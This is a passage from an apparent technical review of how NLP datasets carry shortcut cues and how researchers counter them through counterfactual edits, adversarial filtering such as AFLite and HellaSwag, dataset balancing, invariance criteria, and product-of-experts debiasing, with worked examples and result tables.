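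The experiments used the crowdworkers' edits of IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. Across four pretrained models, PairCFR beat every baseline, including ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of unedited examples, on three of four outside datasets for each task. Some of the gains were small. When Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar loss separately, it added only 0.8 points to RoBERTa's 69.7% on MNLI.

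### Diversity and the plain-data control

Chen and colleagues claim that machine edits are more diverse than crowdworkers' edits. They support this with Self-BLEU, which measures how much the examples in a set share word sequences, so a lower score means more variety. DISCO's edits scored 0.23 and the crowdworkers' scored 0.79. But Self-BLEU only measures diversity of wording, and DISCO always fills a blank in the premise, so thousands of different phrases could still belong to a few perturbation types.

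Some evidence suggests that training on one editor's counterfactuals improves performance on another's. Adding DISCO's data raised RoBERTa's consistency on human-edited pairs from 59.1% to 64.1%, while adding the much smaller human-edited set raised it to 63.6%. A stricter test would be to train on some perturbation types and test on others, as Joshi and He did. Polyjuice's codes would make this easy, but Wu and colleagues used them to guide generation and did not report results for withheld types.

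They included the plain-data control that Chen and colleagues left out. Each RoBERTa model in the next table was trained on 20,000 SNLI pairs plus 1,574 more examples of one kind.

| Test | More ordinary pairs | Human edits | Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| MNLI (matched) | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Human-edited SNLI | 72.8% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Single-word changes | 86.4% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
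| DNC challenge set | 54.5% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| Stress tests | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.1% |

Polyjuice helped on some challenge sets but made no difference on MNLI. For sentiment, it raised accuracy by 1.6 and 1.8 points on two sets of tweets and by 0.1 points on Yelp reviews.

Even these NLI gains depended on someone choosing what to edit. In a pilot, randomly chosen Polyjuice edits seemed no more useful than the same amount of ordinary data, so Wu and colleagues targeted particular patterns, such as prepositions. The gains also disappeared when edits made up too large a share of the training set, for instance when there were as many edits as originals.

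## Adversarial filtering and the limits of a balanced dataset

Edits and counterexamples weaken a shortcut by adding to the training data, while adversarial filtering removes data. It drops examples that a deliberately simple model answers correctly too easily, or wrong answer choices that the model rules out too easily, on the assumption that such a limited model must be using a shortcut. Nobody has to identify the cue first, so filtering can catch cues that people have missed, but this also makes it hard to know what a filter has removed.

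### Replacing easy wrong answers in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers et al., 2018) developed the method for a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each of its 113,000 questions begins with a video caption, such as one about a woman taking a seat at a piano, and offers four continuations. The right answer is usually the video's next caption. People who write wrong answers leave traces of their methods, as they did in SNLI, so the researchers had a small language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They then chose among these endings in four steps.

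1. Give each caption nine of the wrong endings, and split the captions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. For each caption in the test part, take two wrong endings that the classifier recognised and swap them for endings that it scores as more plausible.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

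The classifier combined four small models that had access only to style, such as sentence length, word choice and the order of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowdworkers then checked the endings, and each final question had one right answer and three wrong ones.

The best model of the time scored 59.2% on SWAG, while people scored 88%. A word-counting classifier scored 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, so SWAG had far fewer obvious word cues than SNLI. Zellers and colleagues still expected subtle cues to remain because their filter covered only style.

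### The AFLite algorithm

SWAG's method needs a supply of replacement answers. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes whole examples instead, so it works on any labelled dataset. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used it as follows.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the tuned model to turn every remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
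2. Choose 10,000 examples at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings and use it to predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining data. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 examples or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

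Suppose 20 of the classifiers did not train on an example, and 17 of them predict its label correctly. Its score is 17/20 = 0.85, which is above the threshold, so AFLite deletes it unless 500 other examples score higher. In that case, it stays for another round and gets a new score.

Linear classifiers take little compute to train, and the large model never needs retraining. They also detect shared patterns reasonably well. If a linear classifier can predict the answer to an unseen question from its embedding alone, many other questions probably follow the same pattern.

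WinoGrande consists of questions about what a word refers to. In the classic example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote such questions in pairs, called twins. AFLite reduced about 47,000 questions to 12,282. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, compared with 94.0% for people.

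AFLite deleted one pair of sentences about a monkey that loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can answer by matching the positive adjective to the thing the monkey likes. Counting single words would miss this pattern, and Sakaguchi and colleagues present AFLite's ability to catch it as an advantage. However, knowing that animals play with what excites them is arguably part of the common sense the dataset should test.

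AFLite also broke up many of the twins, leaving about a third of the remaining questions without a partner. The pairing was meant to stop individual words from favouring one answer.

### Filtering SNLI

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same algorithm to make a benchmark harder and to produce better training data. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers filtered SNLI's training and test examples using embeddings from models of different strength. The table gives accuracy on each version of the dataset.

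| Version of SNLI | Training pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Random subset | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point fall. Repeating the filtering also mattered, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues used a single model to remove the easiest examples in one step.

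The hypothesis-only scores show that the filter removed many of the cues left by SNLI's writers, even though nobody had specified those cues in advance. Some of the remaining 48.5% may come from a new imbalance, since the filtered dataset has many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

For the second purpose, the researchers filtered less aggressively, keeping 182,000 pairs. They trained RoBERTa on these pairs, tested it on other datasets, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

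| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostic set, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests of meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests with typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The filtered pairs gave far better results on HANS than a random subset of the same size, and better results than the full dataset. On other tests, the differences between the filtered and full datasets were small, and neither was consistently better. On questions about who did what to whom, for example, the filtered pairs gave 69.9% and the full dataset 72.6%.

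The HANS scores cover only the pairs where the right answer is non-entailment, so a model could also improve on them by answering "entailment" less often. This partly happened with the inversion examples that Min and colleagues added to MNLI. Le Bras and colleagues do not report scores on the entailed half of HANS, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better use of grammar.

In a similar experiment on photographs, training on the full dataset worked clearly better. An image classifier scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs when trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% when trained on a random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on all of it. The filtered examples were more useful than a random sample of the same size, but not useful enough to make up for the deleted data.

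### Valid examples lost and doubtful ones kept

An example can be easy for a model because it contains a shortcut or because the inference itself is simple. AFLite deleted an SNLI pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". This is a valid inference that any competent model should make easily. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove such examples.

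It may also keep mistakes. If an annotator gave a pair the wrong label, classifiers trained on other pairs will usually predict the right one. The pair then gets a low predictability score and stays in the dataset. Two of the pairs that AFLite retained have debatable labels:

- The premise shows an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The label is neutral.
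- The premise shows a footballer kicking the ball towards the goal, and the hypothesis has a player passing the ball. The label is contradiction.

People's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. Mislabelled pairs may have become more common, or the remaining pairs may have been correctly labelled but difficult. Nobody counted the errors directly. In a small artificial dataset, AFLite removed most of the deliberately mislabelled points, but those points also carried an artificial cue that real annotation errors may lack.

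WinoGrande provides stronger evidence that filtering can remove too much. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it performed at chance. When they trained it on 10,234 questions from the larger set, which included those that AFLite had removed, it scored 74.7% on the same filtered test. The removed questions must therefore have taught RoBERTa something that also helped it answer the difficult ones. Training might have failed to get started on such hard questions alone, but in that case the easy ones would still have helped it learn. Methods that train against a model of the shortcut avoid this loss by giving easy examples less weight instead of deleting them.

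### From SWAG to HellaSwag

The SNLI results also show how much a filter's effect depends on the model used to build it. RoBERTa scored about 16 points higher on data filtered with ESIM, an older model, than on data filtered with its own embeddings. A filter removes examples that are easy for the model used to build it, but the remaining examples may still be easy for a stronger model.

This happened to SWAG within months. BERT scored over 86%, close to the human score, largely by learning to recognise machine-written text. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found this by fine-tuning BERT on altered versions of the questions. Without the captions, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. With the words of each ending also shuffled, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had achieved on the intact questions.

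Rerunning the old procedure with BERT as the filter never brought BERT's accuracy below about 75%, because SWAG's small language model had not generated enough convincing wrong endings to choose from. When the researchers generated the endings with OpenAI's GPT instead, accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering therefore needs both a strong classifier and a generator that produces convincing wrong answers.

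The HellaSwag dataset uses GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and it adds how-to articles from WikiHow. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so much of what it had learned was specific to SWAG.

Zellers and colleagues estimated from the scores of existing models that reaching human level would take a billion hours of pretraining on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Models came close in about two years. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that models had reached 93% on HellaSwag and 90% on WinoGrande. These scores alone don't show whether the newer models had acquired common sense or found subtler cues. The HellaSwag researchers had planned to respond to such progress with another dataset, built using the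 latest models as adversaries. Schwartz and Stanovsky call this cycle an arms race and question whether it can end.

### Testing every word for a link to the label

An end to the cycle would require a dataset without any usable cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, who argued that no single word should predict the label, give this goal a formal definition. In what they call a competency problem,

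p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y| for every feature xᵢ and label y,

where |Y| is the number of labels. In their analysis, the features are individual words. All the information about the label must then come from how words combine.

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who starts with unbiased examples and discards some. Suppose there are two labels, and the writer discards negative examples containing "amazing" with probability r. Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain the word. If r is 0.2, their share rises from 50% to about 56%.

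To find such biases, they count how often a word occurs (n) and the share of those occurrences that have a given label (p̂). They then calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. Because they test 28,000 words at once, they set a strict threshold, which works out at a z of about 5.

For example, if a word occurs 500 times and 40% of its uses are in contradictions, z is 3.2 and the test does not flag the word. If the same writers produce ten times as much data with the same habits, z rises to 10 and the test flags it. More data from a biased source therefore makes more cues detectable but does not average them out. Using more writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ.

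SNLI failed the test for very many words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "near", which leans towards entailment. A slight imbalance in a very common word is enough to produce a high z, so a high z doesn't mean that a cue is strong. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up such cues by giving single words, with no other text, to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences could be different.

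The test can also check what filtering does. A related method, dataset cartography, keeps the examples on which a model's predictions vary most during training. In SNLI, those examples had far fewer suspicious words than a random subset of the same size, including both weak and strong cues. But Gardner and colleagues are uneasy about deleting an entire example because of one word. "Nobody" almost always appears in contradictions, so a strict filter could remove the word from the dataset.

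### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the argument about single words and extend it to show that it has no natural stopping point. (Schwartz had also worked on SWAG.) Their first example is a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good". To remove this cue, a developer would have to balance word pairs too, and then longer phrases.

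Their second example is the function XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, a developer would add each of the four combinations again with the opposite output, and the inputs would then no longer predict the output at all. Likewise, if a developer balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest document, identical documents would carry every label equally often, and a model could not learn to predict the label from the text.

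No one proposes removing everything learnable from a dataset, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering with ever stronger models moves in that direction, because a sufficiently capable filter would do so. They leave open whether some intermediate level of filtering could remove all the shortcuts and still leave enough signal. RoBERTa learned nothing from WinoGrande's filtered training set, which suggests that a filter can remove too much signal without anyone noticing.

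They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Much of what people know consists of defaults, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is happy. The default is sometimes wrong, but a reader with no further information should use it. A model could not learn this default from a dataset that balanced happy and unhappy recipients. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where the purpose of balancing is to prevent a model from learning the default.

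Instead of balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training on more text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, relying less on large fine-tuning sets, and letting models decline to answer. Declining might help when the text is ambiguous. A RoBERTa sentiment model was given a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a film was different from what they had expected, and labelled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model had no option to abstain. Schwartz and Stanovsky did not test whether their proposals reduce reliance on shortcuts, and they agree that balancing removes some cues and can improve generalisation.

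### Informativeness and invariance

If a dataset can't be completely balanced, developers have to decide which correlations to remove. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties that this choice depends on. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label. A small set of restaurant reviews shows that neither property determines the other.

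Suppose that 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, since 80% of the reviews that mention it are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review wouldn't change whether the writer was pleased. Relying on the food word is therefore a shortcut in the usual sense, and it would fail in a town where most sushi reviews are positive.

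Suppose that half of the positive reviews say the food "is delicious" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, so Gardner and colleagues' test would flag neither, but changing either one reverses the label. Real reviews rarely use negation half the time, so "delicious" will predict the label, and the test will flag it even though it causes the sentiment.

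Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be a shortcut, but that correlation alone doesn't make it one. Someone who understands the task has to judge which features shouldn't matter, and he recommends concentrating on those that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. An automatic filter such as AFLite cannot distinguish these features from legitimate ones, because its scores depend only on how well the embeddings predict the label.

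### Whether text causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the idea of invariance to a model's predictions. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. Let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

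f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

An ordinary review comes without a counterfactual version, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet on ordinary data. These conditions depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

- **The label causes the text.** A viewer decides on a star rating and writes a review to match, and Z is the genre. Among reviews with the same rating, the predictions must have the same distribution for every genre.
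- **The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. If a hidden common cause links sentiment and votes, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.

Enforcing the wrong condition can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 70% of romance reviews and 30% of horror reviews are positive. A perfect predictor of the rating meets the first condition, because it gives the same answer for all reviews with the same rating, but it fails the second because it predicts positive ratings more often for romance than for horror. To meet the second condition, it would have to misclassify some reviews.

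For the helpfulness votes, it is the other way round. Suppose that books attract cheerful reviewers and generous voters, and that a predictor uses only how detailed a review is, which is unrelated to sentiment. This predictor meets the second condition. But if a book review and a shoe review have the same number of votes, the book review is probably less detailed, because book voters are more generous. It is probably also more cheerful. Among reviews with equal votes, the predictions are therefore related to sentiment, so the first condition would penalise the predictor even though it does not use sentiment at all.

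In practice, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the distributions of predictions, measured either overall or within each label. Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance, but no closer check is possible with ordinary data. They also prove that when the label causes the text, and only the non-causal link between Z and the label changes, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant predictor on the new one. The result needs further assumptions when the text causes the label.

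The theory works best for cues like "horror" in film reviews, which have no bearing on the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that language tasks more often involve features that the label depends on, and that for these features the goal should not be to make words uninformative or predictions invariant. Negation in NLI seems to be such a feature, since a model that learned to ignore "not" would make new mistakes.

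## Training against a model of the shortcut: product of experts and its variants

Developers can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without changing the data, by adjusting how much the model gains from each correct answer. If "not" by itself predicts contradiction, the main model should gain little by predicting contradiction for the same reason. To measure what the shortcut predicts, developers train a second classifier, called the bias-only model, that can use only the shortcut.

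Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use two stages.

1. Train the bias-only model on the training set. For cues in the hypothesis, its input could be the hypothesis without the premise. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues gave a linear classifier five features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.
2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the main model on the full text. For each example, multiply the two models' probabilities label by label, rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and compute the loss from them.

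If p stands for the main model's probabilities and b for the bias-only model's, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

This combination is called a product of experts. After training, developers use only the main model. Any predictor can serve as the bias-only model. If the main model is a reward model, for example, the bias-only model can predict from answer length alone.

### How the product changes the gradient

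Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. An untrained main model gives every label 1/3, so the combined probabilities, after normalizing the product, are the same as the bias-only model's. The gradient on the correct label's score has magnitude 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the combined probability of that label. It is 0.2 if the pair is a contradiction and 0.9 if it is not. In ordinary training it would be 0.67 in both cases.

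The effect is clearer over ten such pairs, eight of them contradictions. In ordinary training, the eight push the main model's score for contradiction up by 0.67 each and the other two push it down by 0.33 each, a net upward push of 4.7. With the product, the eight push it up by 0.2 each and the two push it down by 0.8 each. These sum to zero, so the pairs do not train the main model to link "not" with contradiction. It can still reduce its loss by learning whatever distinguishes the two exceptions from the other eight pairs.

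*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) describes three cases. If the bias-only model is confident and correct, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives all labels similar probabilities, training proceeds as usual. If the bias-only model is confident and wrong, the main model keeps learning from the example even after it predicts the right label by itself. For example, if the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.8, and the bias-only model gives it 0.1 and another label 0.8, the product gives the right label only 0.47. The gradient is then 0.53 instead of 0.2.

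### The independence assumption

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let x_b be the shortcut in an example, x_r everything else in it, and c the label. Then

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) p(x_b | c, x_r).

If the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent given the label, the last factor is just p(x_b | c). A second use of Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) p(c | x_b) / p(c).

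Training fits the product to the left-hand side. The bias-only model provides p(c | x_b), and p(c) makes no difference if all labels are equally common. The main model therefore has to learn p(c | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. Developers could not train a model to make this prediction directly, because they cannot remove a shortcut like word overlap from a sentence pair.

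The argument also requires the bias-only model's probabilities to be accurate. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show that the best main model is proportional to p(c | x) divided by b, so errors in b carry over into it. Suppose the bias-only model in the example above gave contradiction a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8. The eight contradictions would push the contradiction score up by a total of 0.4 and the two exceptions would push it down by 1.9, so the main model would learn to avoid predicting contradiction whenever "not" appeared.

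Xiong and colleagues prove that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, the debiased model gets worse as the error grows. They found that existing bias-only models for MNLI and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, produce inaccurate probabilities. They therefore recalibrate the bias-only model before using it to train the debiased model, for instance by dividing its scores by a learned constant, and report that this consistently improved out-of-distribution accuracy.

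The independence assumption can also fail, and Clark and colleagues built a synthetic test for this case, called Dependent. They added a code at the start of each MNLI hypothesis and a marker at the end. In 80% of the training examples, the code indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the marker was "0". In the other 20%, the code was random and the marker was "1". The bias-only model saw only the code, so it could not separate the two groups, but the main model could use the marker to do so.

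An accurate bias-only model would give the label indicated by the code a probability of about 79%, whatever the marker. When the marker is "1", the code is unrelated to the label, so 79% is far too high. The main model learned to correct the product by lowering its own probability for that label, which gave it a new bias against the cue. Used alone on examples marked "1", it gave the label indicated by the code an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

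Real data may have the same structure, since about half of the MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic have a negation only in the premise. Only the main model can detect this pattern, because the bias-only model's input is limited to word overlap.

### Learned-mixin and its penalty

Clark and colleagues' solution, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

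p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a learned vector. The function g is never negative, so the main model cannot invert the bias-only model's predictions. The combination is the ordinary product when g is 1 and reduces to the main model alone when g is 0.

On the Dependent test, g was close to 0 where the code was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. The label named by a random code then got 34.5%, close to the unbiased figure. The next table gives accuracy after training on three synthetic shortcuts and testing with random codes. The code names the right label 80% of the time in the Indicator data but only 3% of the time in the Excluder data, where it rules one label out. Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the correct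 label.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, with random codes in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did badly on the Excluder data because the bias-only model assigned the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. The weights were nearly equal, so training barely differed from ordinary training.

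Learned-mixin can fail when the main model learns the shortcut itself and sets g close to 0, which reduces the method to ordinary training. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with distracting sentences, where the bias-only model chose sentences that shared words with the question. The average g was 0.13, and F1 was 42.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training and 47.2 for the plain product of experts.

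To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j.

H is the entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread evenly over the labels. A larger g concentrates the bias-only model's contribution on fewer labels and so lowers the penalty. On Adversarial SQuAD, the penalty raised the average g to 5.16 and F1 to 51.8, but F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

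A serious caveat to these gains is that Clark and colleagues tuned λ on the test sets themselves, as earlier work had done, because they had no development data with a suitable shift. The chosen values span a 400-fold range, from 0.005 to 2, so a developer without the test set would have little idea where to start. Even without the penalty, learned-mixin raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% on a visual question-answering test in which the usual answers change, while the plain product reached 39.9%. The tuned penalty added another 3.4 points.

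### Other ways to use a bias-only model

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the product independently. They add the two models' raw scores before the softmax and train the main model to supply what the bias-only model lacks, which they call residual fitting. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Apart from a constant, their loss is

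−log p_y + log Σ_k b_k p_k,

where p_y is the main model's probability for the correct label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is large when the main model favours the same labels as the bias-only model.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the two models at the same time. They keep the bias-only model's loss from changing any part that the models share, since the main model would otherwise learn the shortcut through it. They also propose the debiased focal loss,

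−(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y.

With γ = 1 this is reweighting. Their default is γ = 2, which gives an example with b_y = 0.8 a weight of 0.04.

Confidence regularization lowers the model's confidence on examples that the shortcut can solve, instead of lowering their weight. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a teacher, an ordinary model with the same architecture as the main one. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities t according to b_y and train the main model to match the result:

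s_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y), with loss −Σ_j s_j log p_j.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 98% to the right label and 1% to each of the other two. If b_y is 0.1, the target for the right label is 97%. If b_y is 0.8, the target falls to 56%. The main model still learns the right answer from such an example, but with less certainty.

A calculation shows how much of a shortcut each loss removes. Suppose a cue predicts the correct label 80% of the time, the other two labels are equally likely when it is wrong, and the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. A fully trained main model with no other evidence would then give the cued label these probabilities.

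| Method | Probability for the cued label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% |
| Confidence regularization | 50% |
| Reweighting | 47% |
| Product of experts or residual fitting | 33% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 16% |

Only product of experts removes this cue exactly. Confidence regularization and reweighting leave some of it, and the debiased focal loss makes the model use it as evidence against the label. With real text, the result also depends on what else the model can learn and how accurate the bias-only model is.

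### Scores on HANS and MNLI

Every experiment in the next table used BERT, trained on MNLI with a bias-only model for word overlap. The last two columns split the HANS score by whether the overlap heuristics give the right answer (entailed pairs) or the wrong one (non-entailed pairs). Utama and colleagues did not report this split.

| Experiment | Method | MNLI | HANS | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
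| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98% | 26% |
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 78% | 61% |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 65% | 71% |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98% | 30% |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96% | 36% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% | 98% | 25% |
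| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% | 96% | 37% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% | 90% | 49% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% | – | – |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 69.1% | – | – |

Plain reweighting did better than every ensemble in Clark and colleagues' experiment, including the one with a penalty tuned on HANS. They saw large differences between runs and suspected that the ensembles made BERT more unstable. Reweighting's 1.3-point lead over the product of experts is weak evidence that it works better, because Utama and colleagues reran the product and got 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Reweighting, the product, the debiased focal loss and confidence regularization have all scored about 69% on HANS.

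The methods differ more on MNLI. In Utama and colleagues' rerun, product of experts lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set, while confidence regularization lost none. The loss came largely from examples that the bias-only model could solve, because product of experts gives the main model little training signal on them. Multiplying the bias-only model's predictions back in at test time restored the MNLI score, but also the poor HANS score.

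Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, which makes no adjustment for the shortcut, raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 64.4%, about 40% of confidence regularization's total improvement.

The split HANS scores show a larger problem. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the product raised accuracy on misleading pairs from 26% to 71% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98% to 65%. On the lexical overlap part, accuracy rose from 49% to 81% on misleading pairs and fell from 96% to 54% on entailed pairs, so the average dropped from 73% to 68%. Reweighting left that average unchanged. The product's overall gains came from the subsequence and constituent parts, where the averages rose from 54% to 66% and from 61% to 70%. Confidence regularization shows a similar pattern, gaining only 0.9 points on lexical overlap but 13.8 and 9.3 points on the other two parts. These methods clearly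 make BERT less likely to answer "entailment", but there is much weaker evidence that they teach it to use word order.

He et al. measured F1 on HANS instead of accuracy, so their scores don't fit in the table. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 67 on entailed pairs and 0 on the rest, and ordinary BERT was close to that. Residual fitting with handcrafted overlap features raised F1 on misleading pairs from 8 to 71 for lexical overlap, from 0 to 41 for subsequences and from 12 to 61 for constituents. F1 on entailed pairs also rose, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. They trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

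The experiment by He and colleagues also shows why reducing the influence of easy examples is better than deleting them. When they deleted every example that the same bias-only model got right, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%. Its F1 on entailed HANS pairs was 10 or lower, which means it rejected almost every entailment.

All of these methods need enough training examples where the shortcut fails. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for recognising duplicate questions, has few, because word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of its training examples. Utama and colleagues trained models on this dataset and tested them on PAWS, where the two questions in each pair share most of their words whether or not they are duplicates.

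| Method | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, not duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0% | 19.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |

Each method raised accuracy on the other pairs but lowered it on duplicates. He and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the shortcut solves every training example. The bias-only model is then always right, so the main model receives no gradient and only new data can help.

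### Whether the fix reaches other cues

Training against a bias-only model for one shortcut does little to reduce reliance on another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a bias-only model for hypothesis cues, with one for word overlap, and with both. To use both, they multiplied BERT's probabilities by those of the two bias-only models. They tested the trained models on HANS and on hard MNLI pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

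| Bias-only model in the product | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 68.0% |

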